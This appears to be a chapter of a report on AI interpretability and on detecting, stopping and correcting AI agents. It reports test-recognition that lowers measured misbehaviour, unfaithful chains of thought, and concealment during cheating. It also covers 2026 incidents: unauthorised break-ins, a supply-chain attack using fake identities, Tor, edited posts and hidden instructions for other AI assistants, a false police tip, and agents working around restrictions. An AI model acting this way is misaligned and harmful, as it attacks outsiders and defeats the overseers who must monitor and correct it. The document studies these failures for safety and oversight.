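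A copy can also reach the right answer through different steps from the original model, as Rudin argued about simplified copies in general. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an online research post on the type of replacement Anthropic used, tests this on a toy model whose workings are known. The penalty for active features led the replacement to show several steps as one. If the same happens in Claude, the Texas step is still fairly likely to be real, since the bias would tend to hide such a step rather than invent it. The shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" is more doubtful.

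### A practical test that simpler tools won

In the same month, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. They reasoned that the features should help with a practical task if they were the model's real concepts. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests to a chatbot, including types of request that were absent from the detector's training data.

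The competing method was a linear probe, one of the simplest tools in machine learning. Researchers collect activations from harmful and harmless requests and fit a weighted sum of them to tell the two apart:

probability of harmful intent = σ(v·x + a),

where σ is the logistic curve and the algorithm learns v and a from the labelled examples. The probe was almost perfect, even on the new types of request. A detector based on the single best autoencoder feature could not even fit its training examples. With about 20 features it could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new types. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

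A linear probe fitted to the autoencoder's reconstructions also did significantly worse on new types of request than one fitted to the original activations. The autoencoder had therefore lost some information about harmful intent, which helps explain the failure.

The autoencoders did help the researchers find a fault in their data. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections with different formatting, so a detector could have learned to recognize the formatting instead of the intent. The researchers discovered this by reading the features, much as people found the asthma rule by reading the pneumonia rules. Smith and colleagues concluded that autoencoders are useful for finding things nobody was looking for, but that the field had invested too much in them, and the team gave further work on them a lower priority.

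However, a linear probe can flag a harmful request without explaining why the model represents it that way or showing what the model will do next. Someone also has to know what to look for to label the examples.

### Useful answers or full understanding

By December 2025, the Google DeepMind team had given up on complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team proposes that researchers pick a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. The team had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error in autoencoders, and found afterwards that it had learned little about whether they were useful. It also argues that most existing techniques struggle with what now matters most, such as long chains of reasoning and agents that use software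 tools.

Its main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developers intend, and the rate had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers therefore looked for the pattern of activations that distinguishes a test from a real situation. They obtained one by comparing the model's activations on just two contrasting prompts, and then subtracted it while the model was working:

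x′ = x − αv,

where v is the pattern and α sets how much of it to remove. Misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The model had passed the tests partly because it could tell that they were tests, and the researchers found this out without knowing how the model recognised them. Patterns from sparse autoencoders did no better than the one from two prompts.

Some of the bad behaviour behind the 8% figure might have been a side effect of the experiment, because altering a network's activations can disturb it in unintended ways. The DeepMind team names this as a core difficulty of such experiments. Even so, the result made the original 0% no longer believable, which was useful information for a company deciding whether to release a model.

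*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the older goal of fully understanding how networks work. It argues that this understanding helps diagnose problems. Someone who only observes behaviour learns a little from each experiment and may form a misleading picture, while a programmer who can step through the code often discovers several false assumptions at once. The essay also argues that a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working on the next model without warning, and that knowing why it works improves the chance of predicting when it will fail.

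The best evidence for this position comes from the weight-sparse models that Gao and colleagues trained at OpenAI, in which as few as one weight in a thousand differs from zero. The circuit that closes a quotation in computer code has only 12 parts and 9 connections. One part detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. A later attention component copies this type from the opening mark. When the researchers froze everything else in the network at its average value, performance on the task stayed almost intact, but removing only the circuit ruined it.

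A second circuit determines whether to end a list with one closing bracket or two. It measures how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal over the text so far. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute the average, predicted that the model would then get the bracket wrong, and found that it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers could not have predicted this failure from a linear probe, because they needed to know how the model measures nesting depth.

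These models and their tasks are tiny, and the researchers took about a day to interpret each circuit by hand. Sparse models also need far more computing power than ordinary ones (see the credit scoring section), and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the ability of the leading models. They hope to use sparse models to understand ordinary ones, by training a sparse model to match an ordinary one layer by layer. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the weights left in a sparse model can each be explained on their own, which is not true of ordinary models.

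No one disputes that the field is far from full understanding. The OpenAI essay itself states that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation that researchers have devised. A commenter on the essay doubts that full understanding makes sense as a goal, because a model contains far more detail than any person could absorb, so nobody could answer arbitrary questions about it. If the goal is only to give well-supported answers to particular questions, the commenter adds, it is hard to see how it differs from the pragmatic approach.

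An essay in AI Frontiers goes further and argues that the whole project is misguided. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, and an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would be billions of times smaller. If such a summary were accurate, the model would not have needed to be so large. The summary would omit unusual cases, where failures are most likely. The essay argues that AI researchers should instead study broad patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather without following individual molecules. It also cites a 2023 DeepMind study of a model with 70 billion parameters. After months of work, the researchers found a group of components involved in one task, but those components became less effective when the task's format changed slightly.

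I find this argument convincing against trying to explain a large model completely, but much less convincing against trying to answer a single question about it. One sentence is enough to say whether Claude passed through "Texas" on the way to "Austin", however large the model is. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because the broad patterns the essay recommends are much like the one Anthropic's researchers subtracted from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They mainly disagree about whether such partial tools will keep working on more capable models. Nobody can test that yet, which is a reason to keep funding some of the slower work.

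The pragmatic side has a danger too. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that once researchers judge their work by a number, they will focus on raising it at the expense of understanding the model. The post says Anthropic's newest method fails by both standards.

### Putting activations into words

Anthropic introduced that method, the natural language autoencoder, in May 2026. It replaces the dictionary of features with ordinary English, so that no one has to guess what a feature means. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation x and writes a short text about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training adjusts both copies to minimise the average of

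‖x − R(V(x))‖²,

where V(x) is the verbalizer's text and R turns it back into numbers. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the text must have carried most of the information in it.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how Anthropic keeps it in English. Before the main training, Anthropic trains the verbalizer on summaries, written by Claude, of the text that came before each activation. It then penalizes the verbalizer for drifting from that style. The finished systems recover about 60–80% of the variation in the activations, and each reads only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network.

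In one demonstration, Claude had to write the second line of a rhyming couplet. Before it began the line, the verbalizer's text mentioned ending on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in that text, used the reconstructor to convert both versions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activations. The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time, so the word in the text corresponded to something that influenced Claude's choice. The earlier circuit tracing had found the same kind of planning.

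Anthropic used the method in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. These are its main findings.

- **Recognising tests.** In a test of whether the model would do something destructive while writing code, such as deleting important files, the verbalizer's texts referred to being tested 16% of the time, though the model never wrote this itself. On a standard set of programming problems the figure was 26%. In real conversations, from users who had agreed to the use of their data for training, it was below 1%.
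- **Concealment.** In one case Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and the texts described thoughts about how to avoid detection.
- **Replies in the wrong language.** An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. The texts treated an English-speaking user as Russian, which led researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the questions but not the answers.

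The language case is the most convincing because anyone could inspect the faulty examples. The researchers got a lead from the text and found the evidence in the data. The concealment case rests much more on the wording of the text.

The figures on test recognition fall somewhere in between. Anthropic checked them by making test prompts more realistic and by strengthening or weakening the relevant activations, and the figures moved as expected. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use, but object that it need not be a belief about being tested. If the state were only a response to artificial wording or the layout typical of benchmarks, the same changes would affect it in the same way. The difference matters to anyone who reads the text as the model's own account of what it thinks, but it may not matter much to an auditor, since either state could lead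 a model to behave better in tests than in real use.

Their general criticism is that the training can produce sentences that identify an activation without explaining it. A sentence could lead the reconstructor to the right activation and still be false, just as a library's shelf mark leads to one book without describing its contents. In one of Anthropic's examples, the verbalizer's output falsely stated that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". A reader can catch an invented quotation by checking the original text, but there is no such text to check for a claim about the model's motives. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods before relying on them.

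*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that more training does not reduce the rate of verifiably false claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that, as training continued in three families of open models, the texts became more useful for predicting what a model would do but also contained more and more unsupported detail. Chen proposes a training signal that rewards a text for describing the whole range of activations it could apply to. This slowed the growth of unsupported detail without making the texts less useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced the number of false claims, partly by letting the verbalizer draw on several layers. Their tests include whether the texts reveal that a hint misled a model. Results on every test improved early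 in training, but some later got worse.

The best way to judge such a tool is to test it on a model with a hidden trait that the testers already know. Anthropic's researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive, which showed up as dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An auditor then had to find the single motive behind them. The auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools, in both cases without access to the training data that had created the motive. The improvement is large, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time, even though the researchers had deliberately given the model a motive to find.

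The verbalizer also needs a lot of compute, because it writes hundreds of tokens about each activation it reads. Anthropic considers it impractical to run the verbalizer on every token of a long conversation or to use it to monitor a model throughout training.

### The reasoning a model writes down

Many language models already produce an account of their reasoning, called a chain of thought, in which they work through a problem before answering. Anyone can read this text, but it may not be a faithful record of how the model reached its answer, though it often looks like one.

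Lindsey and colleagues compared some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanations with the circuits that produced its answers. Asked for 36 + 59, the model answered 95. One path in the model estimated that the sum was near 92, another determined that 6 + 9 ends in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had learned to add and to explain addition from different kinds of training, and nothing in that training forced the explanation to match the calculation.

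That explanation came after the answer, but a chain of thought written before the answer can also mislead. The same researchers gave the model calculations with square roots and cosines.

| Task | What the model wrote | What the circuit suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Find the square root of 0.64 | A correct calculation | It did calculate the root |
| Find the cosine of 23,423, with no hint | That it had used a calculator | A guess, with no sign of a calculation |
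| Find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, with a suggested final answer of 4 | A calculation that arrives at 4 | It worked backwards from 4 to get 0.8 |

When the researchers changed the suggested answer in the last case, the chain of thought changed to reach the new one. In the square root problem, a wrong suggestion did not change the final answer. The table describes three chosen examples, and the method might have missed a real calculation in the second.

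Larger studies plant hints in the prompt instead of analysing circuits. For Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, two models trained to reason at length before answering, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an answer the user claimed to prefer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

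So most of the time, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned what had changed the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg warned about this kind of explanation, which is plausible but leaves out the real reason. But the test measures only whether a model mentions one planted influence. The rest of the reasoning may have been accurate. A hint on a multiple-choice question also lets the model answer without needing to reason in writing.

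*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests models on ordinary questions without planted hints. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is giving the same answer to two opposite questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and the reverse. If a model answers yes to both and supports each answer with a different argument, at least one argument probably served to justify an answer it already had. Models trained to reason at length did better than others on these tests, but none was entirely faithful.

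Later research mostly agrees that reasoning models' chains of thought are more faithful than those of other models, but still not reliable. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, although the comparison used only one kind of hint and one set of questions. Other researchers have cut the chain of thought short, inserted mistakes or reworded it to see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not rely on the text to reach it. The results depend on the model, the task and the form of the reasoning, so no single percentage describes how faithful chains of thought are.

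Reasoning models often produce a long private draft followed by a shorter answer, and one of the studies that *Lie to Me* discusses found that the draft may be more faithful than the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines such differences in models whose weights are public. If a company shows only the answer, users may miss an influence mentioned in the draft.

An unfaithful chain of thought can still be useful to someone watching for trouble. When a problem is too hard to solve in one step, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them again, so the text affects what comes next. The text is only part of the cause, as in Berkeley's driving model, because a language model also relies on its activations. *Lie to Me* cites work that separates faithfulness from "monitorability", which is how well a reader can detect important facts about a model's behaviour from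 its reasoning. Everything in a chain of thought can be accurate, but the model can still be hard to monitor if the text leaves out a key factor.

An Anthropic paper from July 2026 suggests why some omissions may be hard to avoid. According to a summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of the company's research, Claude can report on and reason with a small set of representations, while a much larger amount of its processing is automatic. If that is right, the two paths that produced 95 may belong to the automatic part, and asking the model to be more honest would not make it mention them.

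### Which questions have answers

Researchers can now answer some specific questions about a large model, provided they can check the answer in another way. They can change a particular concept inside the model to test whether it influenced a response. They can also test whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and whether a strange habit comes from faulty training data. This work requires skill and access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

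Nobody can yet show that a model lacks a particular motive or behavior. An audit that finds no hidden motive may have missed one, as most attempts did in Anthropic's test. Every current method leaves out part of the model, and DeepMind's experiment showed that the missing part can contain what a safety check is meant to find. No laboratory can therefore give a regulator proof that a model will never deceive its users.

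The legal duties in earlier sections are more modest, but language models would make even those harder to meet. If a lender used a language model to decide on loans and copied the reasons for each refusal from its chain of thought, the hint experiments suggest that those reasons could omit the one that mattered. Circuit tracing would be far too slow and unreliable to check thousands of refusals. The lender could still check a reason by changing the fact it cites in the application and running the model again, which works even if nobody can read the model's internals.

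## Detecting, stopping and correcting a system: the Pentagon's principle and the agent incidents of 2026

Nobody can yet prove from a language model's internals that it will behave well, so the people responsible for one need ways to notice when it misbehaves and respond. The US Department of Defense included this aim in the five AI principles it adopted in February 2020, under which its systems were to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. According to *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, a governable system does its intended job while "possessing the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences". The department must also have "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

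### What the Pentagon asked for

The definition requires three abilities. Detecting unintended behaviour means noticing that a system is doing something nobody meant it to do. Avoiding it means preventing that behaviour or keeping it from doing harm. Disengaging a system means taking it off a task, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot, and deactivating it means switching it off.

The definition does not mention correction, so a department that switched off every faulty system and never repaired one would satisfy it. The duty to disengage or deactivate also covers only "deployed" systems, but the AI agents in the best-documented incidents of 2026 misbehaved during tests and internal work.

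The wording also leaves open who or what may stop a system. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, drafted the principles in 2019. Its *AI Principles* called for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation", but the department dropped the words "human or automated". An automatic stop is faster, but a false alarm can trigger it and shut down a system that people need.

The department published a strategy for carrying out the principles in 2022 and a Responsible AI Toolkit in 2023. The toolkit gives a project team questions to answer at each stage of development, including how it will keep logs and monitor the system in use, and points the team to existing software. It helps the team plan for monitoring and shutdown, but the team still has to build both. A 2023 directive on autonomous weapons refers to the principles and repeats the requirement for a way to disengage or deactivate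 a system.

Critics saw early that the difficulty would be carrying out the principles. In CSIS's *AI Principles and the Challenge of Implementation*, written before the department adopted them, Morgan Dwyer called the principles good overall but noted that the same advisory board had just urged the Pentagon to maximise speed in software development. Congress had also created ways to buy new technology that bypassed traditional oversight. Dwyer asked whether the principles would be strict requirements or features a team could trade away, how much oversight the department could automate, and who would have the authority to settle conflicts between safety and speed. The definition of "governable" leaves all these questions open. For example, it sets no time limit for detecting a fault and does not name anyone who must be able to stop a system.

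The principles are probably still formally in effect in 2026. The page that announced them now has a banner placing it in a "historical collection" and warning that some of its information may be outdated, but the banner does not repeal them. However, the department's January 2026 AI strategy emphasizes speed, so Dwyer's question about who settles the conflict has become more pressing.

### Logs and monitors

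A log records what a system did. For an AI agent, it is usually a transcript of everything the model wrote, the commands it issued and the replies it received. Investigators can use logs to reconstruct an incident, but a log does not alert anyone to a problem and is useful only once someone looks at it.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came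 across them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth case. It dated from January, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about seven months.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, which would take a person reading one a minute about 4,000 working years. A first automated scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them. Those would still take one reader 77 working years, so Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

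A program that reads logs and raises an alarm is called a monitor. Monitors make detection possible on this scale, but when misbehaviour is rare, most of their alarms are false. If p is the share of runs in which a model misbehaves, s the share of those runs that the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless runs that it flags by mistake, then

share of alarms that are real = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f).

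Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of a million runs, and a monitor catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The monitor raises 95 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, and whoever checks them will soon expect to find nothing. Applying a second monitor of the same quality to only the flagged runs reduces the false alarms to about 100 and the real ones to about 90. This assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful when both rely on similar models, and more so when a model reviews transcripts of related models.

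Monitors also differ in when they act. One that reads transcripts afterwards can only report what happened. One that checks each action before the agent carries it out can prevent harm, but it slows the agent down and has less context to judge from. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, describes a monitor of this second kind, which looks for unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, which combines all three abilities in the Pentagon's principle. However, it works only for the behaviour it was designed to recognise, and might well miss an agent filling in a form on a website the agent was allowed to visit.

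### Limits, stops and repairs

Limits on access, by contrast, work even if nobody notices what an agent is doing. An agent with no internet connection cannot attack anyone there, whatever it is trying to do. But an agent without access can do less, and a test without access is less realistic. As a compromise, a developer might let an agent read web pages but not submit forms, or let it reach only approved sites. Such rules have gaps, since an agent can send information out inside the web addresses it asks to read.

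A stop mechanism ends the program, cuts its connections or revokes its passwords. It is the simplest of these tools for software that runs on the operator's own machines, and operators can use it without understanding the model. But it cannot recall emails the agent has already sent or remove code it has already published. It also cannot stop an action that takes a second and goes unnoticed until the following week.

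Operators can correct a system by restoring an earlier version, which developers normally keep. This is quick and removes any fault that the latest update introduced, but not faults that the earlier version shares.

Developers can address such a fault by retraining the model on further examples of how it should behave. However, retraining changes a great many weights slightly, and nobody can inspect the result as Caruana's team could inspect a redrawn graph in its pneumonia model. Developers have to test the retrained model to see whether the fault has gone. These tests can mislead them, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

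### The UK test of July 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, set agents a cybersecurity challenge in which they had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

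UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of the runs, an agent went beyond the challenge and took action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among the 43 runs of its model Mythos 5, or about one run in five. The tenth was one of 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, software that anyone can use and propose changes to. This is called a supply-chain attack because it reaches its targets through software they already trust. The agent researched the people who maintained the project and proposed a change containing the code. It then created several fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier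 posts to make them look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also tried to plant hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants to follow.

The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. The monitoring was for general security and was not designed to watch the agents, so an agent using ordinary connections might have gone unnoticed for longer.

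The team that ran the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and soon found the malicious proposal. Within an hour, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. It also cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. None of the agents had tried to break out of the sandbox, the closed environment that separates them from AISI's other systems, or to attack those systems.

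Ending the runs did not undo what the agents had already done, so AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users they had contacted. One agent had posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used these. Stopping only that agent would have left its accounts and instructions available to later ones.

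AISI found no resulting harm, in large part because of people outside the institute. A human maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

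Flaws in the test were part of the cause. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge could not be solved within its intended limits, but agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

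AISI is building finer network controls for these tests, and staff must justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. It is also adding monitors that can block an action during a test, and checks to confirm that each task can be solved as intended. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed.

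### Would an instruction have been enough?

In a later AISI study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped Mythos 5. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the last summary before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 steps, with another program simulating the internet so that nothing could reach a real target. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the limits of the task.

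After an average of about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of bounds. Even with 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every sample. In the Pentagon's terms, the model could detect an unintended consequence when asked about it, but this did not lead it to avoid one.

The researchers then added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%). The instruction made a very large difference, and AISI would have been wise to include one in July. But 12% is a high failure rate for a barrier, and with only 25 samples the true rate could be between about 3% and 31%. The researchers note that operators would normally put such a rule in the main instructions, where a model might be more likely to follow it.

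Because a model's answers can differ from its actions, one possible safeguard is a separate program that asks the model about each risky step and blocks the step if the model answers that it would do harm. This would catch some attacks, but it would probably have failed in July, because Mythos 5 usually gave the wrong answer without the researchers' additions.

Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. In some cases it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of justification that they judged clearly invalid. All of them favoured the maintainer being simulated, and the researchers found no such bad arguments for the maintainer being real. This one-sidedness supports their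 suggestion that the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", which reaches whatever conclusion allows the task to continue.

Such reasoning also weakens monitors that read a model's chain of thought. A monitor looking for plans to harm someone may instead find an explanation, wrong but untroubled, that no real person is involved. Anthropic concluded that its own after-the-event monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the earlier incidents for this reason. A monitor that looks at actions, such as creating several accounts and using them to praise one's own code, would be harder to mislead in this way. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, so in many attacks a monitor would also have found no stated concern in the text.

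Going back to an earlier model would not have solved the problem. Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as well as the newer Mythos 5.1, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, produced no attacks to analyse. Anthropic's later training may have worked, but the researchers think the improvement may come partly from the model's greater awareness that someone might be testing it. They excluded another model, GPT-6 Astra, from these comparisons because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

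All of the experiment's results come from simulations, so a model that noticed this would have been right to say the people in it were not real. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously when a model gives that excuse, because in July Mythos 5 said the same of people who were real.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July, a week before the attack on the open-source project, a much smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, explains that Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out.

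The police did not notice the tip because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them. They looked for it only after Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* dates that notice to 7 October, 81 days after the event. Part of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the tip, and the rest came between the discovery and the notice. These are separate failures, because a better monitor would shorten only the first part. Faster reporting depends on having someone whose job is to inform the people affected.

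Two days later, the company published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It groups the behaviour into four kinds:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token;
- using services that shorten web addresses to get around the limits of Claude's own tool for fetching pages.

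Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier. This is a company's assessment of its own product, and outsiders cannot easily check it because Anthropic withheld some details and the names of the organisations, partly at the organisations' request. In the Philadelphia case, though, the spam filter is evidence for Anthropic's assessment.

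Anthropic classes most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle when it cannot complete a task as given. Mythos 5 had done much the same in the UK test. The false tip fits the label less well, since the model met no obstacle. Its job was to carry out tasks on real pages, and nobody had excluded pages where a task could mislead the police. Better training might have taught the model to hold back, but using a copy of the website with a form that sent nothing would have prevented the harm however the model behaved.

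The company found these cases in a review of its models' activity that began in July, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). Сизов takes this as a sign that Anthropic knew too little about what its software was doing at the time. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can monitor and control its agents. It also acknowledges that training in good behaviour does not yet go far enough for skills such as searching the web and operating a computer, and is changing its training. Tests will have to show whether the new training works.

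### Late detection, quick shutdown

The three cases with the clearest dates have a common pattern.

| | Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | False police tip by Claude Haiku 4.5 | Attack on open-source project by Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | January 2026 | 18 July | 25–28 July |
| Who noticed | Anthropic, while collecting transcripts for METR | Anthropic, in a review of its models' activity | AISI's security team, through a general alert |
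| When | August | By 7 October | 28 July |
| What people stopped | Nothing, as the run was long over | Nothing at the time; later, live internet access in all internal evaluations | All runs, within an hour |
| What they corrected | Search of logs widened | Agencies told; training being changed | Material removed from GitHub; access limits and monitors being added |

Detection was late in every case. Shutdown never failed, though in two cases there was nothing left to shut down. In the UK test, where a shutdown mattered, the agents had been misbehaving for up to three days, and AISI needed an hour to stop them. A monitor that caught the first unsanctioned action would have prevented most of that misbehaviour, whereas an instant stop button would have shortened it by only an hour.

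This is only partly encouraging about shutdown, because none of these agents tried to avoid being switched off and all of them ran on machines their operators controlled. The cases provide no evidence about shutting down a model that copies itself elsewhere or hides from the people who might stop it. Concealment is already somewhat of a concern. Anthropic says Claude never tried to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents in the four earlier break-ins, but in the UK test Mythos 5 edited its posts and one of the agents left instructions for others.

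Correction is the hardest part to judge. AISI and Anthropic could change network settings and see immediately that they worked, but neither can be sure that a retrained model no longer tends to work around obstacles. The most reliable corrections so far have therefore been changes to the model's environment. These may be enough for tests, but they are less help to a business that wants an agent to book travel or answer customers on the open internet.

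### Can a person do the job?

Many laws and policies rely on a person to supervise the system. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), reviewed 41 such policies. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to overrule the machine, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that they share a weakness: the evidence suggests that people often cannot do what the policies ask. People defer to wrong advice, override good advice, and have trouble telling the two apart.

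Green's second objection is that such policies can make matters worse. A government that would hesitate to let a flawed algorithm decide on benefits or bail may go ahead once an official has to approve each decision. If the official cannot catch the errors, the policy has led the government to use a bad system, and the official takes the blame when the system fails.

Hospital experiments in which clinicians followed biased models support the same conclusion, but the evidence from public officials is more mixed. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported three experiments in the Netherlands in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants were no more inclined to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, they followed advice from either source more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group. This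 pattern did not appear among civil servants tested shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm used to detect benefit fraud. People may therefore fail as overseers because of prejudices unrelated to trust in machines, and publicity about a failure may make people more careful, at least for a while.

People can also catch errors in real work. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a US child welfare hotline where a technical fault sometimes made the software show staff the wrong risk score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), they found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. Staff could compare the score with information from the caller and from official records. Similarly, the maintainer who refused Mythos 5's code could examine the code and was free to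 reject it.

An overseer of AI agents usually has neither advantage. The agents in the UK test worked through many steps on their own, and nobody read their output as they worked. AISI's later scan of 40,000 transcripts covered close to four million messages, far more than its staff could have read in real time. People did well once they had a specific alarm and a specific machine to examine. This suggests a division of labour in which software monitors continuously and people investigate and decide, but the people then depend on the software to alert them.

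The best reply to Green is that organisations can design oversight and measure how well people do it, as they can with any other task. They can design it to meet Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, such as real power to intervene and enough knowledge to use it. Airports already measure this kind of work for luggage screeners. X-ray software inserts images of fictitious weapons into pictures of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. This produces a detection rate for each screener and keeps screeners alert even though real weapons are rare.

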